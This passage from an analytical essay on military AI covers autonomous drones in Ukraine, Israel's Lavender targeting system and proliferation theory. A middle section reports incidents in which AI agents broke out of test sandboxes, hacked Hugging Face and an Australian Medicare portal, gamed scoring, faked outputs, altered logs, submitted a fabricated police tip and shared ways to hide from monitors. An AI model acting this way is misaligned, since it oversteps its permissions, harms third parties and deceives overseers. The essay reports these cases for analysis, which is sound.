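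The remaining alternative is that somebody loaded the exact position or a picture of one particular tank before launch. In that case a person chose the target, and the drone was closer to a cheap cruise missile. The only evidence against this is the drone's code. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition software was unencrypted, so investigators could read which types of target it was programmed to find. A drone that had been given a specific target would not need a list of target types.

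In Staples (2026), *The AI drone that killed on its own*, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. The code seems to be better proof, because anyone can buy the chip through resellers, similar chips have turned up in other Russian weapons, and the chip can steer a drone as easily as it can select a target.

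All of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. But Meduza notes that the article does not show the remains of the drone that hit the wall. Readers therefore have to take the investigators' word that it had the same equipment.

Ukraine has reasons to publicise a Russian weapon that many governments want to ban and that runs on an American chip. But the accusation could also expose Kyiv to criticism, because Ukraine's own forces are testing AI that selects targets by itself in occupied Crimea, as the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledged in July. Outsiders could also check the physical evidence, and an independent laboratory with access to the computers could settle most of the remaining doubts. Investigators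 had found similar wreckage before the July attack, and officials say that Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

If the investigators are right, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a chosen site, such as a petrol station. Near the site, the software searched for an object that resembled its training examples, such as a propane tank, and steered the drone at it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the last step, but it leaves out the choice of site. Somebody decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, which endangered anyone nearby, whatever the software did on arrival.

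The drone killed the three people by flying into a wall, apparently after recognising the right kind of object or while on its way to find one. The immediate cause was therefore not a mistaken choice of target, and a piloted drone can also hit a wall. But autonomy removed the chance that a pilot might have noticed the wall, or the people sheltering near it, and turned away. Nobody can know whether a Russian pilot would have done so, so the strike is much better evidence that armies are handing the final choice to software than that the software's choice caused the deaths.

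### The test near Bakhmut

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) takes its title from a New Scientist report of 10 June 2026. New Scientist's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. He described a single test two years earlier, in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode".

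Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the interview, in which Kokhanovskyy says the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. They searched an area and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

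Almost everything reported about the attacks comes from the maker, including the number of drones, the mode they were in, the absence of a link and the result. Nobody watched the attacks, so the people who ran the test inferred the deaths afterwards from another drone's footage. A soldier seen lying in a field near Bakhmut in 2024 could have died from many other causes. The public accounts don't give the unit or the exact date, and they don't include footage from the survey flight.

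Later accounts have made the claim more definite. Kokhanovskyy's "couple of soldiers" became two dead in *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which added "if true", and "at least two combatants" in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably never will. Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack.

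A drone maker gains from a reputation for lethal products, which is a reason to doubt the story. But he was describing something his government bans, at an event hosted by its embassy. People don't usually invent a breach of their own country's policy in front of its diplomats, unless they think the policy is about to change, and other officials at the event said they were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. On balance, the test probably took place, and the number of deaths is a rough guess.

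If the survey found everything, the ten drones hit only two men and a truck. Several drones may have hit the same target, and others may have found nothing to attack, but these are few targets for a weapon whose maker said of launching it that "we know everything will be dead". One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is more effective. The test was a one-off, which is consistent with that view, but a legal objection or a wish to keep the matter quiet could also explain it.

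### Lavender

The evidence about targeting software consists mostly of testimony, because software leaves no wreckage to examine. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark residents of Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, Lavender scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. Shereshevsky lists both among the most prominent examples of such software but attributes them to media reports.

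The sources also said that officers had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% correct, after which the army let staff adopt its lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of the people listed had only a loose connection to an armed group or none. The sources did not say that the army had attacked everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of people killed by mistake.

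The 10% figure depends on how "militant" was defined. One source said the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have marked the identification of such people as militants as correct. The error rate under a stricter definition would then be higher than 10%, and checking a larger sample the same way would not have revealed this.

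Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would not catch a man whom the software had listed by mistake, such as one who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

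These accounts partly overlap. A database that combines many sources about each person can also rank people, and both sides agree that a human approved the strikes. They disagree about whether the ranking in practice decided who became a target, and whether the independent examination took place. The Guardian reported that an officer in charge of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described in a 2023 lecture how machine learning helped to find Hamas commanders during fighting in 2021. He too insisted that people made the decisions. The lecture makes the flat denial that the army uses AI to identify militants hard to accept, but it is not evidence about 20-second checks two years later.

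Testimony from six people with direct experience is better evidence than the word of one drone maker. But the six are anonymous, each may have seen only part of the process, and some were evidently unhappy with what they had done. The military described what its rules required, but its soldiers may not have followed them. If the system recorded how long each name stayed on a screen, those records would do much to resolve the dispute, but nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to examine any.

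### The war with Iran

American forces used targeting software in the 2026 war with Iran, but there is even less public evidence of how they used it. Shereshevsky cites reports that such systems had a central role in both American and Israeli operations. The August article in Small Wars Journal treats AI-assisted targeting in that war as fact. It says that under current American concepts, software may detect, identify or rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to strike. This describes American policy, which is similar to the Israeli army's policy in the Lavender dispute.

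As an example of AI in target generation, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the news agency AFP that the Americans had "engaged as many as 1,000 targets per day" (Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, 2026). This is an outside analyst's figure for the busiest days, not an official count.

Even if accurate, the figure of a thousand targets a day measures how fast the Americans attacked, not what the software contributed. At that rate, 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend a full hour on each target, so an average of one target every 86 seconds does not show that human review was cursory. Armed forces that have planned for a war over many years can also start it with target lists that people drew up long before. Judging whether human review was genuine would require figures that are not public: how many targets the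 software proposed, how many of those the reviewers rejected, and how long they took.

The same AFP report mentions analysts who believe that the United States also used autonomous weapons in its attacks on Iran. It gives no weapon, place or date, so the claim is much weaker evidence than the Ukrainian cases. It is reasonably well established that the American military used AI to help find and rank targets in a very fast air campaign. The claim that software rather than people effectively chose the targets is so far a suspicion.

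### Malfunction, delegation and escape

The Patriot shootdowns were malfunctions. The system misclassified one jet and, in the other case, tracked a missile that did not exist. Faulty identification equipment, poor communications and inadequate training contributed as much as the software did, so the Defense Science Board asked for better identification and links between radars as well as more operator control.

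If the drone maker's account is true, soldiers at Bakhmut deliberately delegated the decision to kill. They switched on a mode designed to kill without their approval, and it apparently did. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian operators seem to have delegated the final choice of target to the drone, which then malfunctioned on its way to the target. Abraham's sources also describe delegation, saying that officers knew about one name in ten was wrong and went ahead, but the Israeli military says people never gave up the decision. The evidence from Libya and Iran is too thin to classify either case.

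Some sceptics would say that such delegation is already a loss of human control. Nobody could have stopped the drones near Bakhmut after launch, which fails any standard of meaningful human control. Critics can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a gunner chooses where the shell lands. The drones' operators did not know whom or what the drones would attack until another drone went to look.

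Giving up control on purpose still differs from losing it, because it needs a different remedy. Better testing could have saved the F/A-18, but it would have made the Bakhmut drones more lethal. The people who launched the drones did not want to decide on each attack, and only a rule that binds them, or a change in what they find useful, would return that decision to a human.

None of these cases shows loss of control in the strong sense. The Patriot did not pursue its own aim against its crew or resist when people took back control. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and no Patriot launched again in that campaign. The drones over Zaporizhzhia could not be recalled because somebody had built them without antennas, not because they had evaded an order. Even on the worst account, Lavender produced a list that officers were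 free to ignore.

This absence is weak evidence about more capable AI, because software that matches shapes or scores phone records cannot work against its operators. Armies would use general-purpose AI agents mostly in offices and command posts, where a failure would leave no physical damage for investigators to examine.

### Why the public cases are a biased sample

The public knows a lot about the loss of the Tornado because the dead were allies. Britain held its own inquiry, a minister had to answer to Parliament, and two armed forces had reason to find out what had gone wrong. If the same battery had destroyed an Iraqi airliner or a farmer's aircraft, the United States might have issued only a single statement. Errors probably go unrecorded most often when they kill enemy civilians in places investigators cannot reach.

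Physical evidence is also selective. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned most from drones that failed to explode, because a drone that works destroys its own computer. They could collect the pieces because the drones came down in a city Ukraine holds. When a drone attacks soldiers behind their own lines, the attackers rarely recover the wreckage. According to the August article in Small Wars Journal, a weapon with no data link may also leave no operator logs or video, so even its owners cannot reconstruct what it did.

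Secrecy and self-interest also determine much of what gets reported. The Defense Science Board's full report is still classified. Governments seldom admit to practices that their own policy forbids, while manufacturers like to publicise the first use of a weapon. Victims of an attack want the world to know about it, and anonymous officers tend to speak to journalists when something troubles them. Cases in which software correctly rejected a bad target are unlikely to be reported. Journalists also look for novelty. The Libyan, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia reports each drew attention as a first of some kind, and later strikes like these may get no coverage.

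Inquiries also tend to blame an operator, so counts of causes based on their reports will overstate human error and understate bad design. *Machine Failing* explains that military officers usually staff the boards of inquiry and avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988 mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system.

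Some of these biases make the weapons look worse than they are, because spectacular failures are more likely to become public than routine successes. Others make them look better, because wrong strikes are missed when nobody counts the victims. The cases can therefore show that a kind of failure or delegation has happened, but not how often, since that also requires the number of occasions on which nothing went wrong. The Patriot is the only weapon here with published figures of this kind. They drew on a war with 41,000 friendly flights and three aircrew deaths, and took a year of official work to produce.

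## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

The evidence closest to loss of control in the strong sense comes from civilian AI agents. In 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' computers or bypassed limits on what they could do.

An agent can exceed its instructions for different reasons. Suppose an officer asks one for a neighbouring unit's fuel figures, but the unit's database denies it access. An over-persistent agent breaks in because it can't finish the task any other way. An agent that misunderstands its permissions breaks in because it takes the officer's request as authorisation. An agent with an aim nobody gave it might break in and keep a way back in for purposes unrelated to fuel. Only this last case is loss of control in the strong sense, and only if the officer can't stop the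 agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and use a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and intended each to work alone.

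The agents got round both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service, used it to reach the internet, and looked for help with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

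Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its staff stopped the activity on their own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, and announced a security incident on 16 July. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to the agents on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and it connected them to the Hugging Face incident the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it.

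OpenAI's explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat and rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the hidden answers, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring software would also check how they got the answers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

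Over-persistence is consistent with most of this behaviour. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might yield a solution, so it had not simply misunderstood. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, which shows that agents could recognise the limit.

The agents also showed traces of an unintended aim, which training can produce. OpenAI wanted them to find weaknesses in software, but they pursued a passing score. Some then stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group. The agents also put false outputs into more than 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators studied, and tried to alter logs. These efforts were nearly always aimed at the scoring software, and the investigators found few attempts to deceive people. The operators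 were slow to notice what was happening but could override the agents once they did. OpenAI ended the test runs soon after it understood the situation and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

### The Medicare portal

The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking a hacking test, but a few weeks earlier an internal OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system during an ordinary research task. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the server behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

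The agent read some of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar assurance in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

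OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing billions of past runs. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The company says it wanted to complete its investigation first but should have shared its early findings sooner.

Over-persistence is the more likely explanation, because the agent failed at one agency and then forced its way into another. Misunderstanding is less likely, because making a public statistics site's server run one's own instructions is very different from querying the site, which anyone may do. This judgement is less certain than in the Hugging Face case, where investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

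### False tips and mistaken simulations

In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases involving its Claude models, some of them on American government websites. Anthropic had asked one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model came across a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and used the form there to send the police a made-up tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July.

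Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions had banned logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

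This looks mainly like a misunderstanding of permission, since the model faced no obstacle and nobody had told it not to send forms. But the gap in the instructions only partly explains the incident, because permission to send a form would hardly cover inventing a witness.

In other cases Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token, or evaded the limits on its own browsing tool. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that people give agents vague tasks every day. It judged the harm minimal and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm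 that its monitoring worked.

Anthropic considers four earlier incidents much more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models taking hacking tests gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of these intrusions happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August.

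Anthropic identifies two faults in the models' conduct. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, a misunderstanding that Anthropic's own instructions encouraged. It was also over-persistent, willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. An army that rehearsed with an agent on the network it uses in war could face the same combination, because the agent might mistake a real operation for another exercise.

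### Signs of an aim that nobody gave

Two further reports come closer to resistance. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. In more than 15,000 edits, agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent tried to get round them by posting directions to a backup. But the moderators were not the agents' operators, and tips on cheating could still serve the tasks OpenAI had set.

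Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". An agent might delete such a rule simply because it slowed down a task, so the deletion alone does not show rebellion. If an agent removed the rule and then used its freedom for something unrelated to its task, that would be much stronger evidence that it had an aim of its own.

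The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, appeared in February, before any of these incidents became public. It concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping human control altogether, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

The report left open whether episodes like the chatbot's blackmail threat foreshadow anything worse, and the later incidents partly answer that question. Agents escaped real containment and got into real organisations without a researcher staging the situation, and hundreds of them cooperated. OpenAI also found that the model mainly responsible had cheated more as its training went on, which fits the report's evidence that more capable systems exploit flaws in feedback more often. OpenAI now writes that models are reaching abilities "that could allow for real loss of control". The incidents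 don't overturn the February conclusion, because none of the agents stayed beyond its developer's control after discovery.

### From civilian agents to military ones

The sceptics have good reason to expect similar behaviour from military agents, which would run on similar models. An army also has little use for an agent that gives up at the first locked database. In ExploitGym, agents misbehaved most on tasks that no model had solved, and war produces many tasks with no legitimate solution, such as finding a launcher that has already moved or obtaining data that an ally refuses to share.

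A military agent's intrusion could also have worse consequences. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia responded with a taskforce and a review. If the agent had belonged to a foreign army, the government might have suspected espionage or preparation for an attack, and a claim that nobody had ordered it would have been hard to believe. An enemy inside the network could also send agents orders, such as the "GO" message that one agent obeyed when another agent sent it.

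Critics of the sceptics can reply that military systems may be narrower and more isolated than the agents in these incidents. A drone's matching software has no tools for breaking into anything, and classified networks are normally separate from the internet. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case an "outlier scenario" and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Serious intrusions also seem rare. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as the four it already knew of.

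The reply is convincing for most weapons but weaker for agents in a headquarters, which need access to databases and messages to be useful. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service the company had given them to install software, and Anthropic's models had internet access although they had been told they did not. A fully separate network would prevent an agent that exceeded its instructions from reaching foreign governments, but the agent would still have access to the army's own plans and orders.

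Critics can also point out that the developers detected these incidents, but detection took eight days in the Hugging Face case, almost eight weeks in the Medicare case and about seven months for Claude's January intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, so the remedy may be to run that monitoring everywhere. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but Bot Mutiny reports that the directorate heard about it only on 15 September. Such delays did little harm after a test, but in a war an agent could do a great deal of damage in eight days.

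Sceptics answer that classified systems get less outside scrutiny. Hugging Face raised the alarm because it was the victim, and Australian ministers released almost 100 pages of correspondence after a senator asked for it. An incident on a closed military network may have no outside victim to complain. Even the civilian inquiry into the Hugging Face case was narrow, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and nearly all its data came from a single week. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, but armed forces would probably be reluctant to give such access.

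Armies have inspectors and outside advisers with security clearance, and they can record everything an agent does. The Defense Science Board found serious faults in the Patriot missile system this way. But its full report is still secret, so the public has to trust the Army's account of whether it fixed the faults.

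## Theoretical arguments about the spread of AI weapons and asymmetry

Armed groups have often turned civilian inventions into weapons, and sceptics who expect AI weapons to spread start from that history. Cronin (2020) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, which distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, governments pay for new weapons and restrict access to them, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open one, anybody can buy the new technology, alter it and combine it with other things. Cronin thinks the digital age is open, and that the late nineteenth century, when private inventors produced high explosives and radio, is a better guide to it than the nuclear age.

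Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment", set out in *Power to the People*, concerns which inventions move power from states to small groups. According to Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, she looks for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It also helps if a weapon has many uses, works well with other new technologies and has symbolic appeal. The groups she studied usually adapted common technology instead of seeking out the latest, so her list does not include technical sophistication.

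### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer explosive for industry. Anyone could buy it, and in Oregon it cost 36 cents a pound. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, recounts that competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Armies found dynamite too unstable for artillery, so anarchists learned to make small bombs with it before armies did. According to Hammes, the vast majority of the 1,291 reported bombings in Cronin's data happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

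This pattern suggests that access mattered, but doesn't prove it. Explosives factories served mines, railways and growing cities, and those places probably also had more labour disputes and anarchists. The effect of regulation is somewhat better evidence. Hammes writes that European controls on dynamite reduced bombings, while bombings in the United States, which failed to regulate it, continued until the country dealt with their social causes. If he is right, motive mattered as well as access, and governments can still restrict an open technology after it has spread.

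The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948 and at first did not share it even with allies. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet government began supplying it to win friends and earn money, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany made their own. Rebels defeated state forces 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55% of the time after 1950.

Cronin warns that the rifle was only one cause of this change. European empires were also breaking up, and the superpowers were financing rebels, so the two percentages can't show how much the rifle contributed. The Kalashnikov also fits her theory less well than dynamite does. It came from a state programme and spread because governments chose to supply it. Armed groups can therefore get powerful weapons from friendly states as well as on the commercial market.

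In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin argues that small groups can now mobilise people, strike at a distance and coordinate complex systems, all of which used to require a national army. A small drone with recognition software has most of the traits on her list, though its effectiveness is in doubt. Deborah Avant, one of the book's reviewers, objects that Cronin treats state power as the main source of order and ignores how the same technology helps governments do harm. This objection doesn't make armed groups any less dangerous, but it does mean that a technology can spread widely without weakening states, since states can use it too.

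### One person, many drones

Sceptics also argue that AI, unlike dynamite, removes a limit on how many weapons a small group can use at once. A drone pilot can stay far from the target but normally flies one drone at a time, so five people can usually fly only five at once. If software flies the drones and picks the targets, the same group can launch as many as it can obtain, arm and carry to the launch site. Stuart Russell's warning that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction depends on drones no longer needing a pilot each. Autonomy may also help a group keep its plans secret, because a plot that needs fewer pilots has fewer members who might talk to the police.

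In *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper for the think tank RUSI, O'Neill and two colleagues see the same attraction for armies, which could field more weapons with fewer people. Some of this is already happening. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian units had software that let a group of drones coordinate an attack among themselves, with a single operator still choosing the target.

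If drones don't need pilots, the main limit is how many a group can get. The reviews of Cronin's book mention students at the University of Virginia who printed a phone-navigated drone in about 30 hours for less than $2,500. Printing a hundred would take one printer about four months and cost up to $250,000, and the drones would still be unarmed. Buying finished drones is faster but leaves records. O'Neill and his colleagues think armed groups are unlikely to gather and prepare very large numbers without leaving "a significant footprint". The scaling argument is convincing for dozens of drones, but much less so for thousands, unless a state supplies them.

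### Software that is good enough for terrorists

In the earlier example, a drone searched 1,000 objects for 10 lawful targets, and two in three of the objects it flagged were not lawful targets. A professional army should reject such a weapon, but a terrorist group might not. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) gives three reasons why armies hesitate to let weapons choose targets: the weapons are imprecise, an expensive one may fail, and destroying the wrong thing has political and moral consequences. He argues that all three usually restrain states more than terrorists, who often attack undefended targets with cheap weapons and accept mistakes. Free open-weight models that can tell large vehicles from small ones, or sort people by clothing, might therefore be good enough for terrorists.

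Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now has a company that sells safety services to AI developers, which he acknowledges gives him a commercial interest. His argument is still plausible, and O'Neill and his colleagues give an example that supports it. When the Islamic State group held Mosul, its fighters would have needed software to recognise only two models of tank, because the city had no others.

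However, the groups that tolerate the most errors have the least need for recognition software. If attackers are willing to kill anyone in a crowded square, the software will rarely pick a wrong target because nearly everyone there counts as one, but a bomb with a timer would serve them just as well. The software is more useful to a group that wants to kill particular people, such as one politician, but then a mistake may ruin the attack. The argument works best for groups in between that target a broad category, such as sectarian killers or insurgents who attack any army vehicle.

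Many groups also have reasons to avoid mistakes. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and that indiscriminate killing puts this support at risk. Fishman agrees that many terrorists calibrate their violence carefully. Crude autonomous weapons should therefore appeal most to small groups with few supporters to lose, but these groups are also likely to have the least money and technical help.

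### Homemade, off-the-shelf and specialised weapons

O'Neill and his colleagues divide autonomous weapons into three classes, because a group that can build one kind may be unable to obtain another. They call the homemade class "minimum viable product" and the specialised class "boutique".

| Class | Example | Who can obtain it | Likelihood that it spreads | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade | A hobby drone with free recognition software | Individuals, armed groups and weaker states | Highest | Usually low in small numbers, greater in large ones |
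| Military off-the-shelf | The Israeli Harpy | States and armed groups with enough money or a state sponsor | Slightly lower | Higher, especially in large numbers |
| Specialised | The US Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft | The wealthiest states | Low at present | Very high |

Homemade AI weapons need no rare expertise. O'Neill and his colleagues describe hobbyists who built cat flaps that stay locked when a camera shows the cat carrying prey, including one who learned to program for the project. Programmers are also far more common than nuclear scientists. But weapons made from hobbyist parts are fragile, and their makers test them less than an arms company would.

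A group that can build a weapon also needs a reason to use it. O'Neill and his colleagues use the term "adoption advantage" for how much a new weapon improves on those the user already has. An army with artillery may gain little from a swarm of drones. Armed groups under pressure from a stronger enemy have more reason to experiment, but they also have simpler options, such as roadside bombs and lone attackers. GCSP's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018) adds that armed groups want advanced weapons partly for prestige, so some might adopt an autonomous drone even if an ordinary bomb would do more damage.

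Military off-the-shelf weapons are more dangerous, and groups can get them from states. O'Neill and his colleagues regard Iran as arguably the greatest risk because it has armed the Houthis in Yemen and other allied groups. They compare two attacks on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. In 2006, al-Qaeda sent people and car bombs, but guards killed the attackers before they could damage the plant. The 2019 attack used 25 drones and missiles, which got past advanced air defences and damaged Abqaiq and a second site.

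The second attack is better evidence of what a state can supply than of what an armed group can build. Reviews of Cronin's book credit it to the Houthis, but O'Neill and his colleagues note that Iranian forces reportedly helped with it and may have launched it themselves. The comparison may therefore overstate how much stronger armed groups have become, and the case resembles that of the Kalashnikov more than that of dynamite. The attack also doesn't show what autonomy adds, since a drone or missile can fly to a fixed oil plant without choosing a target.

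Terrorists are very unlikely to obtain specialised weapons such as stealthy combat aircraft or ships that track submarines. But these weapons could threaten another country's nuclear forces and leave its leaders with less time to decide in a crisis.

### Asymmetry in both directions

Sceptics worry about the use of AI weapons by strong states as well as by weaker actors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces the attacker's casualties in an offensive war, and therefore the political damage to its government. A government that expects none of its soldiers to die may find it easier to start a war or to continue one. Lin-Greenberg (2019) notes in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that many scholars and policymakers fear such weapons will make states use force more often. The political scientist Amy Zegart has argued that the low cost of drones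 makes it more feasible for a state to "keep shooting forever".

This argument depends on fear of casualties being an important restraint on governments, which is more plausible for a distant intervention than for a war over a country's own territory. Remote weapons may also reduce the pressure to retaliate after a loss. O'Neill and his colleagues also suggest that an opponent might conclude that a country which sends machines is unwilling to accept the losses of a larger war, and so might take more risks against it.

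Cheap drones let weaker forces do harm that they could not do in open battle. Hammes reports that between 2015 and 2017 separatists in Ukraine used small drones to drop incendiary grenades on four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. He also says the Islamic State group nearly stopped all Iraqi military movement for a day with 70 drone missions. People piloted all these drones remotely, so the examples show what cheap aircraft can do without AI.

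The two kinds of asymmetry may reinforce each other. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that people who cannot hit back at a remote army have more reason to turn to terrorism. If they are right, cheap long-range drones would make that choice easier.

### A cheap drone against an expensive missile

Defending against drones can cost much more than the drones themselves. The Virginia students' printed drone cost $2,500. If a defender shot it down with a $500,000 missile, a price chosen only for illustration, the defender would spend 200 times as much as the attacker. A hundred drones would cost $250,000, and a hundred missiles would cost $50 million, or $100 million if the defender fired two at each drone to be sure of hitting it.

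But the $2,500 covers only an unarmed drone that works. The attacker must also pay for explosives, an onboard computer and the drones that fail. If nine drones in ten crash or lose their way before anyone fires at them, the attacker spends $25,000 for each drone that draws a missile, and the ratio of missile cost to drone cost falls from 200 to 20.

The ratio also leaves out the value of what the missile protects. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of causing $10 million of damage if not intercepted. The expected loss is $5 million, so a missile that costs less than that and is sure to hit is worth firing, even at 200 times the price of the drone.

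The larger problem for the defender is supply. A group with $1 million could buy 400 of these drones. A rich state could find $200 million for 400 missiles but might not have that many in stock, so it has a strong reason to use something cheaper. If guns or jammers brought drones down for $1,000 each, the attacker would spend more than the defender. Jamming the radio link would not work against a drone that needs no link, so autonomy could make one of the cheapest defences less useful.

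### Attempts, successes and severity

Even if AI weapons spread, the harm depends on how groups use them. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard model of risk to examine catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

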